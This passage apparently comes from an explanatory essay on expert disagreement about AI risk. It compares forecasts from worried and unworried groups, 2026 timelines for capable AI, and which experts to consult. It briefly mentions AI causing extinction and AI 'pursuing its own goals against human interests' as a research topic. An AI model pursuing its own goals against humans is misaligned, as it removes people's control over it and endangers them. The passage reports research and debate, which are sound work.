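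The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The unworried group gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, highlights this result as a sign that many unworried participants thought AI could do terrible harm but expected it to take far longer. They also wanted stronger evidence before accepting a claim as extraordinary as human extinction, while the worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments like Bostrom's.

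The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a larger panel, though it hasn't repeated the debate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when people questioned in April and May 2026 expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so superforecasters on this panel were not slower than experts to expect capable AI. They were different people from those in the debate and answered a different question, but their answers are a reminder that someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

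### Which experts to ask

Machine-learning researchers' knowledge of today's systems helps them judge whether training will produce stable goals. It helps much less with questions about what a dominant agent would have reason to do, which belong partly to philosophy and economics. It also doesn't make them good at predicting the future, and *Thousands of AI Authors* notes that its respondents are not known to have unusual forecasting skill.

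Some people on each side think the other is poorly informed. Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the researchers who answered a question about other people's concerns said that fears of future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

Asking specialists in AI risk avoids some of this difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on such risks for at least two years. Even in this group, only 46 per cent listed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests as an area of expertise. Those who did are likely to know the argument well, but people who found it unconvincing had less reason to spend years working on it.
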